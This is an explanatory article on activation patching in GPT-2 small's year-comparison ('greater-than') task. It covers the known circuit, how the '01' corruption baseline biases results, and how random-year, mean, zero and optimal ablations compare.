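# Corruption baselines and metrics in activation patching on the greater-than (year-comparison) task

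## The year-comparison task and how activation patching works

Activation patching is a technique for finding which parts of a neural network produce a particular behaviour. A researcher runs the network on an input, replaces some of its internal values (its activations) with values from elsewhere, usually a run on a slightly different input, and looks at how the output changes. The technique is part of mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to work out what computations trained networks carry out. Researchers also call activation patching causal tracing, interchange intervention or resample ablation.

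Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found that papers tended to differ in how they altered prompts and measured the effect, and worried that published findings might depend on those choices. One task they used to check this is a year comparison. GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, reads "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and should continue with a two-digit number above 32.

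Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) devised the task for *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, where they traced the behaviour to a circuit, a small subset of the model's components and connections. *IBCircuit* (2026) tests a new circuit-finding method on the task because researchers had already studied it, and *Beyond Patching* (2026) includes it and a version about prices among twelve tasks for GPT-2 small.

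### GPT-2 small

The model has 12 layers, a width of 768 and 124 million parameters, according to *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026). Each layer contains 12 attention heads and one multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a small feed-forward network, for a total of 144 heads and 12 MLPs.

The model receives text as tokens. At each token position it keeps a vector of 768 numbers, called the residual stream. Each head and MLP reads from this stream and adds its output back to it, so the final stream at a position is the sum of the token's initial embedding and everything the heads and MLPs added there. The model converts this sum into logits, one raw score for each token in its vocabulary, and then converts the logits into probabilities for the next token.

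Attention heads can copy information from earlier positions to later ones, while each MLP works on one position at a time. GPT-2 makes its prediction at the last position, on the second "17", and the start year is several tokens earlier. An MLP at the last position can therefore use the start year only if some attention head has copied it there.

### The prompts

Every prompt follows the template "The NOUN lasted from the year XXYY to the year XX". Hanna and colleagues took 120 nouns for things that can last (war, dynasty, pilgrimage, coma) from FrameNet, a lexical database. They drew the century XX from 11 to 17 and the start year YY from 02 to 98. Descriptions of the range differ slightly. Hanna and colleagues also report 768 valid years between 1000 and 1899 for their main evaluation, which is more than seven centuries could supply. *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit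 Identification in Language Models* (2024), which constructs its prompts the same way, gives the centuries as 12 to 18.

The limits on YY come from GPT-2's tokeniser, which uses byte-pair encoding, a scheme that gives frequent strings a token of their own. Multiples of 100 and years in the twentieth century are frequent enough to be single tokens, so "1700" is one token, while "1732" splits into "17" and "32". The token "17" is never followed by "00" in ordinary text, so it would be unfair to expect "00" after a prompt that ends in "17". Hanna and colleagues therefore removed all single-token years from the pool of start years.

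Hanna and colleagues also removed the lowest and highest of the remaining years in each century, so that every prompt would have at least one right and one wrong answer that GPT-2 would normally tokenise that way. No year in the century is later than 99, and 01 has no usable earlier year because 00 had already been removed. (01 itself would still count as a wrong answer, since a valid end year must be strictly greater than YY.) 01 therefore never occurs as a start year in the clean data. They used it as a replacement value, but this means the replacement always comes from just outside the range of the clean prompts.

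Some papers on "greater-than" use a different set-up. In *Certified Circuits* (2026), the prompt gives the start year as 1799 and the model must choose between 1800 and 1840, with 1800 as the only right answer. This is closer to a test of counting up by one, and its results don't transfer directly to the original task.

### How well GPT-2 does, and how to score it

With many right answers per prompt, accuracy on a single target token would be a poor score. Hanna and colleagues defined two others. Write p(y) for the probability that the model gives to the two-digit year y. Then:

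- Probability difference = (sum of p(y) over all y > YY) − (sum of p(y) over all y ≤ YY)
- Cutoff sharpness = p(YY+1) − p(YY−1)

For the start year 41, probability difference is the total probability of 42 to 99 minus the total probability of 00 to 41. Cutoff sharpness uses only the start year's two neighbours and equals p(42) − p(40). Both metrics range from −1 to 1, and the papers usually report them as percentages.

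Cutoff sharpness helps detect models that score well without using the start year, though it has little to do with the idea of "greater than" itself. A model that always answered 99 would get a perfect probability difference on every prompt in the dataset, but its cutoff sharpness would be zero for every start year except 98.

On 10,000 prompts, GPT-2 small reached an average probability difference of 81.7% (standard deviation 19.3) and a cutoff sharpness of 6.0% (standard deviation 7.2). Since the probabilities of valid and invalid years can't add up to more than 100%, the first figure means that invalid years received at most about 9% on average. The model spreads probability over many valid years, so a step of six points from one side of the start year to the other is steep. If it divided 85% evenly among seventeen valid years, for example, each would get only 5%.

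A plot of the average output by year shows the same thing. Probability is low up to and including YY, jumps immediately after it, and drops again 15 to 20 years later. Hanna and colleagues suspect that the later drop reflects how long wars, dynasties and pilgrimages tend to last in the training data, which is a reasonable guess. The drop means that the model's output depends on more than which number is larger. GPT-2 assigns different probabilities to 42 and 99 after 41, although both are equally valid.

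Other tests also show that the model can do the task. In Hanna and colleagues' tests, the most probable continuation was always valid, as were 98.6% of the five most probable. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) reports a success rate of about 99% for GPT-2. *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* reports a rerun on just 100 prompts, with a somewhat lower probability difference of 76.96% and a cutoff sharpness of 5.57%, both well within the spread of the original scores. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) reports that three larger models, Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, can also do the task, each giving a valid top answer 99.6% of the time.

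This ability is narrow, however. Given a prompt about a war that *ended* in 17YY and *started* in 17-something, GPT-2 still predicts numbers above YY, when it should predict numbers below YY. Given "17YY is smaller than 17", it repeats YY.

### Patching one pair of prompts

Patching requires a second prompt. On their poster for the study, Hanna and colleagues pair the clean prompt "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" with a corrupted prompt that replaces 1741 with 1701. Only the YY token differs, so the two prompts have the same number of tokens and each activation in one run has an exact counterpart in the other.

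Suppose the question is whether a particular attention head helps GPT-2 with the task. One way to test it goes like this:

1. Run the model on the corrupted prompt (1701) and cache the head's output.
2. Run the model on the clean prompt (1741), but when the computation reaches that head, replace its output with the cached one.
3. Let the rest of the model carry on as normal, all the way to the probabilities.
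4. Compare the result with an ordinary run on the clean prompt.

The scoring in step 4 still uses 41 as the start year. If the head produces much the same output for both prompts, the swap changes almost nothing. If the head passes on information about the start year, later components now receive information about 01 instead of 41. The model may then assign more probability to years such as 12 or 30, which are valid after 1701 but not after 1741, and this lowers the probability difference. Repeating the swap for all 144 heads shows which ones matter and how much.

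Such a map can miss components that the model depends on heavily. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) stress in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that patching reveals components that respond to the *difference* between the two prompts. A head that registers the century, or detects that a year should come next, produces the same output for 1741 and 1701, so swapping that output has no effect.

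### Noising and denoising

The procedure above puts corrupted activations into a clean run, which Heimersheim and Nanda call noising. It tests whether a component is necessary for the behaviour. In denoising, the researcher caches activations from the clean prompt, runs the model on the corrupted one, and restores a single clean activation to see how much of the original behaviour returns. This tests whether restoring the component is sufficient to bring the behaviour back.

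Noising and denoising can identify different components. Suppose two heads both bring the start year to the last position, and a later MLP needs only one of them. Noising one head has no effect, because the other still supplies the clean year, 41, but denoising either head restores the answer. If the MLP needs both heads, noising either one breaks the behaviour, but denoising only one has no effect, because the other still supplies the corrupted year, 01. Heimersheim and Nanda describe these cases as OR gates and AND gates.

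Real models contain something like both. On a different GPT-2 small task, researchers found backup heads that take over when a main head stops working, which is roughly an OR gate. The backup heads tend to compensate only partly (for 70% of the lost effect in one study that Heimersheim and Nanda cite), so noising makes the main head look less important but doesn't hide its effect completely.

Denoising can miss earlier parts of a circuit, because an activation from late in the clean run already includes the results of earlier steps. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer turns the combination into "Prize". Noising identifies both the head and the neuron, but denoising identifies only the neuron, because restoring its clean activation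 is enough to produce "Prize".

The two best-known studies of the year task patch in opposite directions. Hanna and colleagues put activations from the 01 prompt into clean runs. Zhang and Nanda restored clean activations in corrupted runs and left comparison with the reverse direction to future work. Where the two studies list different heads, the difference could come from the direction of patching, the replacement values or the metric.

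### Whole outputs and single paths

Patching experiments also differ in how much of the model each swap changes. Zhang and Nanda replaced the whole output of an attention head at all token positions, so everything downstream that reads from the head receives the replacement. This method is simple, but it can't distinguish a component that affects the logits directly from one that acts only through later components.

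Path patching can. The technique first appeared in a 2022 study by Wang and colleagues, and Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended it to arbitrary sets of connections. Their running example is a network with two layers, f₀ and f₁, each of which adds its output to a running sum, as in GPT-2:

G(x) = f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x

The input x appears four times on the right-hand side, once for each route from the input to the output. Giving each appearance its own label makes it possible to change them separately:

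G(x₀, x₁, x₂, x₃) = f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀

If all four inputs are the same, this is the original network. Putting the corrupted prompt in both x₁ and x₃ replaces the whole output of f₀. Corrupting only x₁ tests the direct effect of f₀ on the output, because f₁ still receives its normal input. Corrupting only x₃ tests the route from f₀ through f₁.

In GPT-2 small, MLP 10 adds its output to the residual stream, which feeds into the attention heads of layer 11, MLP 11 and the final conversion to logits. Hanna and colleagues patched the direct connection from MLP 10 to the logits by computing the logits with MLP 10's output from the 1701 prompt, while the heads and MLP of layer 11 still received its output from the 1741 prompt. Any change in the answer then comes from that one connection. They patched only the last position in this step, because a component's output at an earlier position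 can't directly affect the final logits.

After finding which components write directly to the logits, they looked for what feeds those components. For example, to measure what layer 10's attention contributes through MLP 10, they patched two routes at once, one from MLP 10 straight to the logits and one that also passes through MLP 11. To save computation, they used a smaller set of 490 prompts for these sweeps, about five for each start year. The resulting circuit, which later papers treat as the reference, consists of a handful of attention heads that feed MLPs 8 to 11.

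Path patching gives finer answers but requires many more experiments, so Heimersheim and Nanda suggest starting with coarse patches and moving to paths later. With either method, the experimenter must choose what to replace an activation with and what to measure afterwards. For the 1741 prompt, the replacement could come from a prompt with 1701 or another ordinary year such as 1763, or it could be an average over many prompts, or zeros. The experimenter could then measure the change in probability difference, in the underlying logits, or in the model's whole output distribution.

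## What replacing the start year with "01" does

Hanna and colleagues found the greater-than circuit that later papers treat as the reference by using 01 as the only replacement start year. They kept a component if giving it the 01 input changed the probability difference enough. The circuit therefore describes the contrast between an ordinary start year and 01. This is a slightly odd choice of year because 01 lies below every year it replaces, and at least one of the circuit's attention heads attends to it only weakly.

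### Searching backwards from the logits

The search covered all 144 attention heads and 12 MLPs. The final residual stream at the last position contains only their outputs and the embedding of the second "17", which holds no information about YY. Any information about the start year that reaches the logits must therefore come directly from these 156 components.

Hanna and colleagues first patched each component's direct connection to the logits. MLPs 8, 9, 10 and 11 stood out, and so did one attention head, 9.1. To find what supplies the start year to the MLPs, they then took the MLPs one at a time, starting with the latest:

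1. For MLP 11, they patched the route from each earlier component through MLP 11 to the logits. MLP 11 depends mostly on MLPs 8, 9 and 10.
2. For MLP 10, they patched its two routes to the logits together. It depends mostly on MLPs 8 and 9.
3. MLP 9 can pass through or skip two later MLPs, which gives it four routes to the logits within the circuit. It depends mostly on MLP 8 and head 9.1. (In GPT-2, each layer's attention runs before its MLP, so head 9.1 can feed MLP 9.)
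4. MLP 8 has eight such routes. It depends on six attention heads: 5.1, 5.5, 6.9, 7.10, 8.8 and 8.11.

Many of these heads also affect the logits directly, though more weakly than the MLPs, so Hanna and colleagues kept those connections too. Their circuit has seven heads and four MLPs. The heads bring the start year to the last position, and the MLPs turn it into a preference for later years.

In an appendix, Hanna and colleagues followed the heads' inputs back to the start-year token. An attention head's queries and keys determine where it attends, and its values determine what it copies from there. Patching the values at the YY position led back to MLPs 0 to 3 and to heads 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. In this longer circuit, the early layers process the embedding of the start year before the seven heads copy it forward. They left the queries out of this analysis and gave them clean inputs when testing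 the longer circuit.

This left the list of the circuit's connections incomplete. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, needed an exact list to test ACDC, an algorithm that automates the search for circuits. Connections from every earlier component to the heads' queries would have made up more than half of the circuit, so they compromised by connecting only the early MLPs, and ended up with 262 connections.

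AutoCircuit, a later software library for patching experiments, bases its version of the circuit, *greaterthan official*, on ACDC's code. A comparison with "the greater-than circuit" in either library is therefore partly a comparison with Conmy and colleagues' choices. They also warn that circuits found by hand probably include some unnecessary connections and miss more important ones. Even so, the circuit has become a useful test case. For example, Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* uses the task to check whether cross-layer transcoders, a newer tool that breaks a model's computation into learned features, can recover a known mechanism.

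### What the heads and MLPs contribute

Hanna and colleagues used the logit lens to see what each component adds. They multiplied each component's output by the matrix that normally converts the final residual stream into logits. The result shows which tokens' logits the component raises or lowers.

The attention heads' outputs spike at the start year. When the prompt contains 1741, a head's output points towards the token "41". That would be wrong as a direct prediction, but it gives the later MLPs the year that the answer has to exceed. MLPs 9 and 10 raise the years above YY, and MLP 11 raises roughly the first 50 of them. MLP 8's output varies with the start year but doesn't separate later years from earlier ones.

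Hanna and colleagues suspected that MLP 8 works mainly by informing the other MLPs. They checked by giving 01 values first to its direct connection to the logits and then to its connections through later MLPs, and they report the same comparison for MLPs 9 and 10. Performance fell as follows:

| Component | 01 on the direct connection | 01 on connections through later MLPs |
|---|---|---|
| MLP 8 | 14% | 39% |
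| MLP 9 | 28% | 32% |
| MLP 10 | 56% | 16% |

MLP 11 is the last MLP, so all of its effect on the answer is direct. The figures are consistent with the suspicion about MLP 8. They also show that the MLPs' effect gradually shifts across the layers, from acting through later MLPs to changing the answer directly.

The percentages aren't shares of a fixed total. The direct effects of MLPs 8, 9 and 10 add up to 98% even without MLP 11. Probability difference can fall below zero, so a swap can in principle reduce it by more than 100% of the original score. Direct and indirect effects also overlap. When MLP 8 passes 01 information to MLP 10, part of the damage reaches the logits through MLP 10's direct connection, which has its own row in the table.

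### Which heads are in the circuit

The paper's text lists heads 7.10 and 8.11, but the caption to a figure of attention patterns and logit-lens results lists 7.11 and 8.10. The caption probably swaps the last digits by mistake, since an appendix describes 7.11 as a head that the original circuit did not contain.

Head 6.1 is harder to explain. Hanna and colleagues list eight heads on their poster, the paper's seven plus 6.1. In the paper, 6.1 appears only on a related task, where GPT-2 continues a rising sequence of numbers ("1599, 1607, 1633, 1679, 17YY, 17"). The circuit for that task needed MLP 7 and two more heads, 7.11 and 6.1.

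The poster may reflect a slightly different version of the analysis. Hanna and colleagues chose components whose effects looked large in heatmaps and gave no numerical cut-off, so a head with a modest effect could easily be included or left out. A later study's inclusion of head 6.1 therefore means little. A study that fails to find head 9.1 is more interesting, because 9.1 was the only head that stood out for its direct effect on the logits.

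### Why Hanna and colleagues chose 01

For applying the method to other problems, Hanna and colleagues recommend a corrupted prompt that forms a minimal pair with the clean prompt, meaning that the two have the same length and differ in only one or two tokens. The corrupted prompt should have a different correct answer. It should also belong to the "same sort of task", because the aim is to activate one circuit with two different inputs.

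They illustrate this with capital cities. If the clean prompt is "Paris is the capital of", then "Rome is the capital of" is a good corrupted prompt because it asks for the same kind of fact, but the answer is Italy instead of France. "Paris is in" is less suitable because it doesn't make clear that the model has to retrieve a particular fact.

The 01 prompt and the original form a minimal pair, and in both the model must predict when something that began in a given year ended. Because the task stays the same, the search should mostly exclude components that only recognise the sentence pattern or the century, which keeps it focused on the start year.

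Replacing the start year with 01 widens the range of valid answers. The valid answers are 42 to 99 for the 1741 prompt and 02 to 99 for the 1701 prompt, so every correct answer to the clean prompt is also correct for the corrupted one. It is therefore less clear that the two prompts have different answers than it is in a capital-city task, where "Italy" is a wrong continuation of "Paris is the capital of".

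Hanna and colleagues describe probability difference as one of a family of metrics that subtract the probability of the corrupted prompt's answer from that of the clean prompt's answer. In the capitals example, the metric is p(France) − p(Italy), so any shift from France towards Italy lowers the score. With years, a component that receives the 01 input can raise the probability of 60, which is a correct answer to the 1701 prompt. This still raises the score on the 1741 prompt, because 60 is correct there too.

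### A swap in one direction

A year y is valid after YY if y > YY, and valid after 01 if y > 01. Replacing YY with 01 therefore has the following effect on the two-digit years:

- 00 and 01 are invalid before and after the swap.
- 02 to YY are invalid before the swap and valid after it.
- YY+1 to 99 are valid before and after the swap.

Only the years from 02 to YY change status, all from invalid to valid. There are YY − 1 of them, which is 4 when the start year is 05, 40 when it is 41, and 89 when it is 90.

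The swap is therefore best at testing whether a component helps keep probability away from the years up to and including YY. Suppose that a component raises all valid years by the same amount. On the 1741 prompt, it raises the years 42 through 99. With its 01 value, it raises 02 through 99, so the valid years are still raised and the damage comes entirely from also raising 02 through 41. If the start year is 05, the swap newly raises only four years and has little effect. The component therefore looks much more important at 41 than at 05, even though it does the same thing in both cases.

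Hanna and colleagues' search averaged over about five prompts for each start year, so replacing the start year with "01" changed the status of about 49 years on average. A component that mattered only for low start years, perhaps by helping GPT-2 tell 05 from 08, would have been unlikely to show up in that average.

If the replacement were a later year, such as 63 for 41, components would mostly raise the probability of years that are still valid after 41. The probability difference might then hardly fall, even if the components depended heavily on the start year. Replacing every start year with 01 avoids this problem because it shifts the start year toward earlier years, where most of the invalid answers are.

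Hanna and colleagues' tests on other prompts illustrate how much the direction of the swap matters. On prompts about a war that "ended in the year 17YY and started in the year 17", GPT-2 uses the greater-than circuit and wrongly predicts a later year. Putting 01 values into the circuit's components improved performance. Hanna and colleagues take this to mean that the swap impedes the circuit causing the wrong behaviour. That is plausible, but the 01 values could instead improve performance by favouring early years, which are correct here. This test can't distinguish the two explanations because the swap always moves towards earlier years.

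### Does 01 push GPT-2 towards wrong years?

Hanna and colleagues expected 01 to increase the model's error, because a component that normally boosts years above YY would, with its 01 value, boost years above 01.

Conmy and colleagues describe the same prompts differently, saying that the 01 sentences "do not have any bias against particular two digit completions". They define corrupted prompts in general as prompts where the task is not present. On this view, using 01 removes information without replacing it with something misleading. This view is in tension with Hanna and colleagues' requirement that both prompts should belong to the same task.

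Conmy and colleagues are nearly right about which answers are *valid*, since every two-digit ending except 00 and 01 makes sense after 1701. But GPT-2 favours roughly the first 15 to 20 years after the start year. If that pattern holds for 01, most of the probability should go to endings between 02 and about 20, though Hanna and colleagues' plots begin at a start year of 02 and don't show this case.

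The two accounts lead to different predictions. Imagine that the whole model receives the 01 prompt and puts all its probability on years that are valid after 01. With no preference among them, it would divide the probability evenly over 02 to 99. With a strong preference for near years, it might divide it evenly over just the twenty years from 02 to 21. Both cases are simplifications, but they show how far apart the scores would be when measured against the original start year:

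| Clean start year | Years that change status | Probability difference, spread over 02–99 | Probability difference, spread over 02–21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 05 | 4 | +92% | +60% |
| 20 | 19 | +61% | −90% |
| 41 | 40 | +18% | −100% |
| 90 | 89 | −82% | −100% |
| Average, 02 to 98 | 49 | 0% | −80% |

An even spread would leave the average score at zero, and the damage would grow steadily as the start year rises. A preference for near years would make the score negative for most prompts, and the damage would level off once the start year reached 21, because every year the model favoured would then be wrong.

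In the closest published result, Hanna and colleagues gave the circuit 01 inputs and the rest of the model clean ones, and got an average of −36.6%. This is clearly below zero, so the 01 inputs seem to do more than remove information. It is also well above −80%, perhaps because the clean parts of the model still contributed something, or because GPT-2's preference for near years is weaker after 01 than in the twenty-year simplification.

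Hanna and colleagues' account therefore looks better for most start years, but it is weak for those just above 01. If the prompt's start year is 1705, for example, a model that behaves as if the war began in 1701 will still mostly give valid answers.

### Neurons that respond to 01

Hanna and colleagues also tested each of the 3,072 neurons in MLP 10 by replacing its direct contribution to the logits with its value on the 01 prompt. Most of these replacements made almost no difference.

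Each neuron has a fixed pattern of tokens that it raises and lowers. The prompt determines only how strongly the neuron activates, which scales the whole pattern up or down. A single neuron therefore can't raise the years above 41 when the start year is 1741 and the years above 63 when it is 1763. The cutoff appears only when the patterns of many neurons add together. The ten most important neurons produce a rough version of greater-than, and the top 100 or 200 produce a sharper one.

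The fourth most important neuron makes GPT-2 more likely to answer with a late year, whatever the start year is. This helps because late years are valid after most start years, but it does little to set the cutoff between invalid and valid years. If such a neuron had the same activation on the 1741 and 1701 prompts, swapping its activation would have no effect, so the experiment would not reveal the neuron's contribution, however much it helped GPT-2 give valid answers.

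Yet this neuron ranks fourth out of 3,072. Its contribution looks fairly constant across start years from 02 to 98, but it must change noticeably at 01 or it wouldn't rank so high. The simplest explanation is that the neuron is less active at 01. The swap would then weaken a general push towards late years and lower the probability difference, even if the neuron did almost nothing to distinguish 41 from 63. (The heatmap could also hide modest differences between ordinary years, so this is only an inference.)

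Hanna and colleagues found further evidence for this when they checked whether the logit lens had distorted their results. The logit lens ignores a normalisation step that GPT-2 applies before it computes the logits, so they compared it with a patching measure: the model's clean logits minus its logits after a neuron received its 01 value. For the three most important neurons, and for the top ten together, the two methods gave essentially the same results apart from scale.

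The logit lens uses only a neuron's clean activation, whereas the patching measure in effect subtracts its activation at 01. The two would agree this closely if the neurons were nearly inactive on the 01 prompt, so for these neurons the swap may work much like switching them off. That is closer to Conmy and colleagues' description than to Hanna and colleagues' own. The negative score for the whole circuit suggests that other parts of the circuit do push towards early years.

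The third most important neuron shows how a replacement year that activates a component could give misleading results. This neuron contributes nothing for start years from about 10 to 50, but it does contribute for years on either side. If it were active at 01, the swap would add its pattern to the 1741 prompt, where it normally contributes nothing, and any resulting damage would make it look important there. The comparison with the logit lens suggests that this didn't happen with this neuron, but it remains a risk with any component that responds to low years in a special way.

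### Weak attention and a leading zero

Hanna and colleagues found that the circuit's attention heads attend to the start year to only roughly the same extent in every prompt, so the year they copy is not the only thing that changes. Their plot for head 7.10 shows that its attention from the last position to the YY position varies with the start year in no simple order, and is rather low at 01. They note that this makes the greater-than behaviour less pronounced after patching.

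A swap to 01 can therefore change a head's output in two ways at once. Let a(YY) be the attention that a head pays to the start year, and v(YY) the information that it would copy from there at full attention. The start year's contribution to the head's output is then a(YY) · v(YY), and the difference between the clean and corrupted runs is:

a(41)v(41) − a(01)v(01) = a(41)[v(41) − v(01)] + [a(41) − a(01)]v(01)

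The part containing v(41) − v(01) reflects which year the head copies. The part containing a(41) − a(01) reflects how strongly the head attends to the year, and it would disappear if the head attended equally to 41 and 01. (Attention weights add up to one, so any attention that leaves the start year goes to other tokens, which changes the output a little further.)

When Hanna and colleagues patched a head's whole contribution, they measured both parts together. If a head attended strongly to every ordinary start year but hardly at all to 01, replacing its output would remove most of the year signal, and the head would look important. But the size of the effect would be a poor measure of how well the head's output distinguishes 41 from, say, 38.

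Giving 01 inputs only to the heads' queries and keys, which control attention, reduced performance by 15% relative to the partial circuit. Giving 01 inputs only to the values, which control what the heads copy, disrupted the circuit entirely. The claim that these heads carry the start year therefore doesn't depend on their weak attention to 01.

Still, 15% is not negligible, since it is about as large as the direct effect of MLP 8, although Hanna and colleagues measured that effect against the full model. The published figure covers the heads as a group, so it can't be used to correct the effect of any single head. Weak attention at 01 could raise one head's apparent importance more than another's and change their ranking.

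A related concern is that the embedding of 01 probably differs from those of most other years. Hanna and colleagues plotted the year embeddings in two dimensions using principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. The years 02 to 09 form a cluster apart from the rest. The plot doesn't include 01, but 01 also starts with a zero and probably belongs in that cluster.

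If so, replacing 41 with 01 changes the size of the number and also moves the token from the main group of years to the group with leading zeros. This happens for 89 of the 97 start years. A component that only distinguished these two groups could therefore respond to the swap on nearly every prompt and appear to track the exact year.

There is little evidence so far that this distorts the results much. When Hanna and colleagues removed the directions they had found with principal component analysis, performance hardly changed. They also removed the start year from the heads' outputs using LEACE, which erases information that a linear model could recover. The probability difference fell from 81.7% to 64.7%, so GPT-2 could still do most of the task. The MLPs may not rely mainly on the visible arrangement of the years.

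A researcher could test for these peculiarities by repeating the search with another low replacement year, such as 12, on prompts with later start years. For the 1741 prompt, 12 would still move the input towards earlier years, but it would make 29 more years valid, compared with 40 for 01. Unlike 01, 12 has no leading zero, and the researcher could check beforehand that the heads attend to it about as strongly as they attend to 41. If a head mattered much less with 12 than with 01, even after allowing for the smaller change in valid years, part of its original score probably came from the peculiarities of 01.

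## Other replacements: random years, means, zeros and noise

Replacing the start year with 01 always lowers it. Other replacements can raise it, blur it or remove it, and some remove much more than the year. Head 7.10, which carries 41 to the last position on the 1741 prompt, shows these differences well.

It helps to split the head's output into two parts. Call its average over the task's prompts m, and call whatever a particular start year adds to that average d(YY). The output is then m + d(41). (The noun and the century also make a difference, which this leaves out.)

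| Replacement | New output of head 7.10 | What the swap does |
|---|---|---|
| 01 prompt | m + d(01) | Exchanges 41 for 01 |
| Prompt with another year, such as 70 | m + d(70) | Exchanges 41 for 70 |
| Mean over the task's prompts | m | Removes 41 |
| Zeros | 0 | Removes 41 and the average output |
| Optimal constant | c | Removes 41 and puts in whichever constant does least damage |

Gaussian noise isn't in the table because researchers add it to the start year's embedding, so it affects head 7.10 only indirectly.

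Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two kinds of harm from a replacement: it can delete information that the model needs, or it can "spoof" later components by giving them false information. For example, a model might choose with certainty between two answers, relying entirely on one component. Without that component's information, the model should give each answer a probability of 50%. The KL divergence from its original output (a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are) would then be log 2, or about 0.69. If the component instead receives its value from the other input, the model becomes certain of the wrong answer and the KL divergence is infinite.

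### Another year

Random-year replacement draws a new start year from the task's own range, 02 to 98, and keeps the noun and century the same. If the draw for the 1741 prompt is 70, the 29 years from 42 to 70 become invalid. The swap therefore tests whether head 7.10 helps GPT-2 give probability to the years just above 41. A swap to 01 can't test this, because those years stay valid.

Random years also avoid some peculiarities of 01, because only 8 of the 97 possible years start with a zero and no single year's attention pattern dominates an average over many draws.

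Probability difference is hard to use for scoring here because it hardly falls, and can even rise, when the replacement is a later year. If the whole model behaved as if the war had begun in 1770, it would put its probability on 71 to 99 and score +100%, well above its normal average. A head that carries the start year correctly could then look useless or even harmful.

Averaging over many draws doesn't solve this. Suppose the model treats the random year as the start year and spreads its probability evenly over the valid years after it. If the random year is the same as the true one or later, the score is +100%. If it is earlier, the score averages 0%. The two cases are about equally common, so the average is about +50%, compared with 0% when 01 is the replacement. If the model instead spreads its probability over only the first 20 years after the replacement, the averages are about +19%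 for random years and −80% for 01. Under either assumption, random years lower the score much less than 01 does, even though both remove the correct start year equally well.

A researcher using random years therefore needs a measure that detects changes in both directions, such as KL divergence. Another option is the total probability of the years between the two start years, here 42 to 70, which should fall when 70 replaces 41.

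Even a replacement from an ordinary prompt can create a combination of values inside the model that no single prompt would produce. If only head 7.10 receives its value from the 1770 prompt, MLP 8 gets 70 from that head and 41 from the other heads that feed it. Li and Janson count such conflicts as a form of spoofing, because the later components did not learn to handle them during training. The same kind of conflict occurs when 01 replaces 41 in a single head.

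### The mean

Mean ablation replaces the head's output with an average. What this removes depends on which prompts go into the average:

- An average over all clean prompts removes the start year, the noun and the century, and keeps whatever the prompts have in common.
- An average over prompts that all have the start year 41 removes the noun and century but keeps the start year. Head 7.10 would look unimportant even if the task depended on it.
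- An average over 01 prompts blurs the nouns and centuries but still contains 01. It is closer to a swap to 01 than to a removal of the year.
- An average over ordinary text would also remove any signal that a year should come next.

A paper that reports "mean ablation" without describing the prompts therefore omits important information. Token positions also matter, and Li and Janson took a separate average at each position, using 20,000 samples. This is straightforward for greater-than because all the prompts have the same length, so each average covers tokens with the same role in the sentence.

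Even an average over all clean prompts may not be neutral. Head 7.10's output points towards the token for the year it copies. If the year-specific parts for the 97 start years were equally long and at right angles to one another, their average would be about a tenth as long as each one (1/√97). The real vectors probably overlap for neighbouring years, so their average would be longer than that. But the MLPs would still receive a weak mixture of many years instead of one clear year, and this mixture may not resemble the output for any actual start year.

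Because the MLPs are not linear, their output for this mixture may differ from the average of their outputs for the individual inputs. For example, a simplified neuron might have an activation of max(0, z − 1), where z is its input. If z is 0 on half of the prompts and 2 on the other half, the neuron's average activation is 0.5. Replacing z with its average of 1 on every prompt makes the activation 0 throughout.

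Li and Janson show that the mean is the best constant replacement if the rest of the model is linear and error is measured as squared distance. They add that it could be arbitrarily bad for highly nonlinear models. Head 7.10 affects the answer partly through the MLPs and partly through a direct path to the logits, so how much nonlinearity matters in its case would have to be measured.

### Zeros

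Zero ablation also removes m, the part of the head's output that is the same on every prompt. For head 7.10, m probably includes a general push towards two-digit years. The later MLPs were trained with this contribution always present, so removing it could disturb them in ways unrelated to 41.

If a head produces the same output on every prompt, replacing that output with its value from an 01 prompt, its value from a random-year prompt or its mean changes nothing. Replacing it with zeros could still damage the answer badly, which would make the head look important for comparing years although it carries no information about them.

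*Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) describes zero ablation as the more aggressive option because zeroing an irrelevant component can push later, relevant components into states they don't normally enter. In its experiments, when zeros replaced the less important parts of a model, more components had to be kept for the model to perform well.

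On the greater-than task, *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* reports that circuits found with mean ablation tend to be more faithful than those found with zero ablation, meaning that they reproduce more of the full model's performance. The two replacements were about equal on the indirect-object task, where GPT-2 completes "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" with "John".

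Conmy and colleagues prefer to swap in activations from other prompts, though they also ran their experiments with zeros. They cite an argument by Chan and colleagues that means and zeros both take a model too far from activations that could actually occur.

Zero ablation can be useful for finding everything that helps GPT-2 give a valid answer. It can detect a push towards late years that is the same on every prompt, which mean ablation leaves in place.

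When Li and Janson used zeros as replacements, they left the first position unchanged. This position holds the same padding token in every sequence, and attention heads may attend to it when nothing else in the text stands out, so it functions more as part of the architecture than as information about the prompt.

### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson's own proposal is to find the constant that does the least damage. In optimal ablation, they start from the mean and adjust the constant by gradient descent until the altered model's output is as close as possible to the original model's output across the task:

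c = the value of a that minimises E[L(M(X, a), M(X))]

Here X is a prompt drawn from the task, M(X) is the normal output, M(X, a) is the output when a replaces the component's value, and L is usually KL divergence. For head 7.10, c might be a vector that the later MLPs can process as an unspecified year.

No replacement that is independent of the prompt can give a lower expected loss than c, the best constant. Zeros and the mean are themselves constants. A value taken from an independently drawn prompt is one of many possible constants, so its expected loss is an average over them, which can't be lower than the loss from c.

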